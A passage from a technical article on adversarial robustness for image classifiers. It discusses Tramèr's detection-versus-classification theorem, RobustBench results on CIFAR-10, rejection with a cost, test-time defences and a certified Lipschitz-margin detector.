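Certified defences make a cleaner comparison because they come with a proof that covers every attack within the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both limits doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results closely match the factor of two in the theorem, but Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative here, because anyone with unlimited computing power could certify an existing robust classifier by checking every input within the limit.

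### Robust classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Robust classification has improved slowly since Tramèr's audit. In 2021, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 was about 66.6%, achieved with extra training data. By April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on benign images. That model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Another model had 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack but 73.10% against a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%.

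*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a randomised model. The paper used a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard. Tramèr warns that defences of this kind are notoriously hard to evaluate.

Some of the old detection claims, if true, would still be breakthroughs. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a classifier exists with 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255. It would be at least as accurate at the smaller limit of 8/255, where no model has yet reached 81%.

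The theorem also casts doubt on one of the newer detectors. Lapid and colleagues report that at most 6% of informed attacks succeeded at a 5% false positive rate, with perturbations limited to 16/255. If their CIFAR-10 classifier was about 95% accurate on benign images, the implied robust accuracy is 84% at 8/255, ten points above the top leaderboard entry. This supports the suspicion that their attack search got stuck. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far easily passes this check, since its results imply a robust accuracy of only about 31% at 4/255.

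Robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones on benign inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and about 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust trailed the best ordinary model by nearly 6 points.

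Applying Tramèr's converse to the top RobustBench entry gives a detector with 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255, if the measured figure is right. But the detector would reject some images that the classifier labels correctly, and these make up about 20% of all benign images.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the detector handles every input within ε of x. A detector that catches 99% of the examples from one oblivious attack doesn't satisfy this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

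The theorem also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which replace a small region of an image, usually lack one. Suppose one patch covers 5 × 5 pixels in a corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another covers the same area in the opposite corner. Each changes 25 pixels, but a single square patch that covers both has to include all 1,024. Text prompts raise the same problem when an attack is defined by its intent. The theorem would apply to prompts if the attacker could change only a fixed number of characters, because edit distance is a metric.

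#### Whether computing power matters

An efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier matched it, but Tramèr doubts that this possibility explains the published claims. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so their failures on new images seem to come from too little data rather than too little computing power. The latest leaderboard gains came from training on synthetic images, which fits this view, although that training also takes more computation.

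Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct an artificial task in which detection depends on computing power. Every benign input includes an encrypted 0, and the correct label flips if the encrypted bit is 1. The attacker replaces the encrypted 0 with an encrypted random bit. If the encryption is secure, no efficient detector can notice the change, and no efficient classifier can do much better than guess the label. A detector with unlimited computing power could decrypt the bit and flag every input whose label had flipped. The likelihood ratio therefore exists, but nobody can compute it in a reasonable time.

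Gluch and colleagues let attackers submit any input, not just one close to a benign original, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply. They also construct a task that requires generating answers rather than choosing labels, and prove that a defence that computes more after seeing the input is stronger on this task than any fixed model. This weakens the case for assuming that Tramèr's slow classifier would have no advantage over existing ones. In practice, however, a 2022 evaluation they cite found that none of the tested defences that adapt to each input improved on fixed ones.

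#### When rejection has a cost

Tramèr's definition lets a detector reject any altered input without penalty, however tiny the change. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that this can hide serious problems. One MNIST detector rejected only 1.82% of benign images and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an L-infinity limit of 0.4. But for 99.3% of test images, it rejected some version altered by no more than 0.02, so an attacker could make the system refuse almost any input.

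They therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two classes, they prove that a classifier robust at ε′ yields a detector robust at ε under this stricter rule. With the best choice of their theorem's free parameter,

ε′ = (1 + α) · ε/2

At α = 0 this is Tramèr's factor of two. At α = 1/4, a detector for attacks of up to 8/255 needs a classifier robust at 5/255 instead of 4/255. At α = 1, rejection does not help. Chen and colleagues show that for some simple distributions no detector can do better.

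#### Seeing the test inputs first

A defender may be able to collect a batch of unlabelled inputs, possibly already attacked, before choosing a model. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, combine this approach with Tramèr's construction. In their analysis, the bound on the training data needed grows linearly with the complexity of the models considered, while the bound for rejection alone grows exponentially. But the procedure may fail to find a suitable model.

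A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues compare this with 66.6% for the best classifier at the same limit. Since rejection roughly doubles the distance a defence can cover, a fairer comparison would be with a classifier at 4/255, where Tramèr lists 79%. Even that comparison is only a guide, because Tramèr's theorem applies to a detector that doesn't change with the test inputs.

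### One score with a guarantee

Under some conditions, a single score can be proven to catch every attack within a limit. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider that Tramèr's construction needs too much computation to deploy. They instead use the classifier's margin, which is the output for the top label minus the output for the runner-up.

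Suppose the classifier has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its outputs change by at most L times the L2 distance the input moves. At the benign original, the wrong label's output is no higher than the correct label's, so moving the input by at most ε can give the wrong label a lead of at most c·L·ε, where c is a small constant. Flagging every input with a margin of c·L·ε or less therefore catches every successful attack within ε, even if the attacker knows the detector.

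The high-confidence attacks that defeated LID are consistent with this, because an ordinary network can have such a large L that even a tiny perturbation can produce a confident mistake. The threshold would then have to be so high that the detector rejected nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately around each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the attacks tested within the limit, but the proof covered only 62–82% of them.

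The main drawback is false positives. At an L2 limit of 0.5, one of the detectors flagged 93.6% of benign CIFAR-10 images. After the classifier was trained on adversarial examples, the detector flagged 32.2% of benign images and still caught at least 99% of attacks. The 0.5 limit is modest, since the low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples in the LID paper averaged 0.37. For an ImageNet classifier at a limit of 0.1, the detector caught every attack tested and flagged only 3.6% of benign images.

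These results are compatible with Tramèr's theorem. A detector that rejects 32.2% of benign images can have a robust accuracy with detection of at most 67.8%, so even a perfect guarantee at distance 0.5 would imply a classifier with at most 67.8% robust accuracy at distance 0.25.
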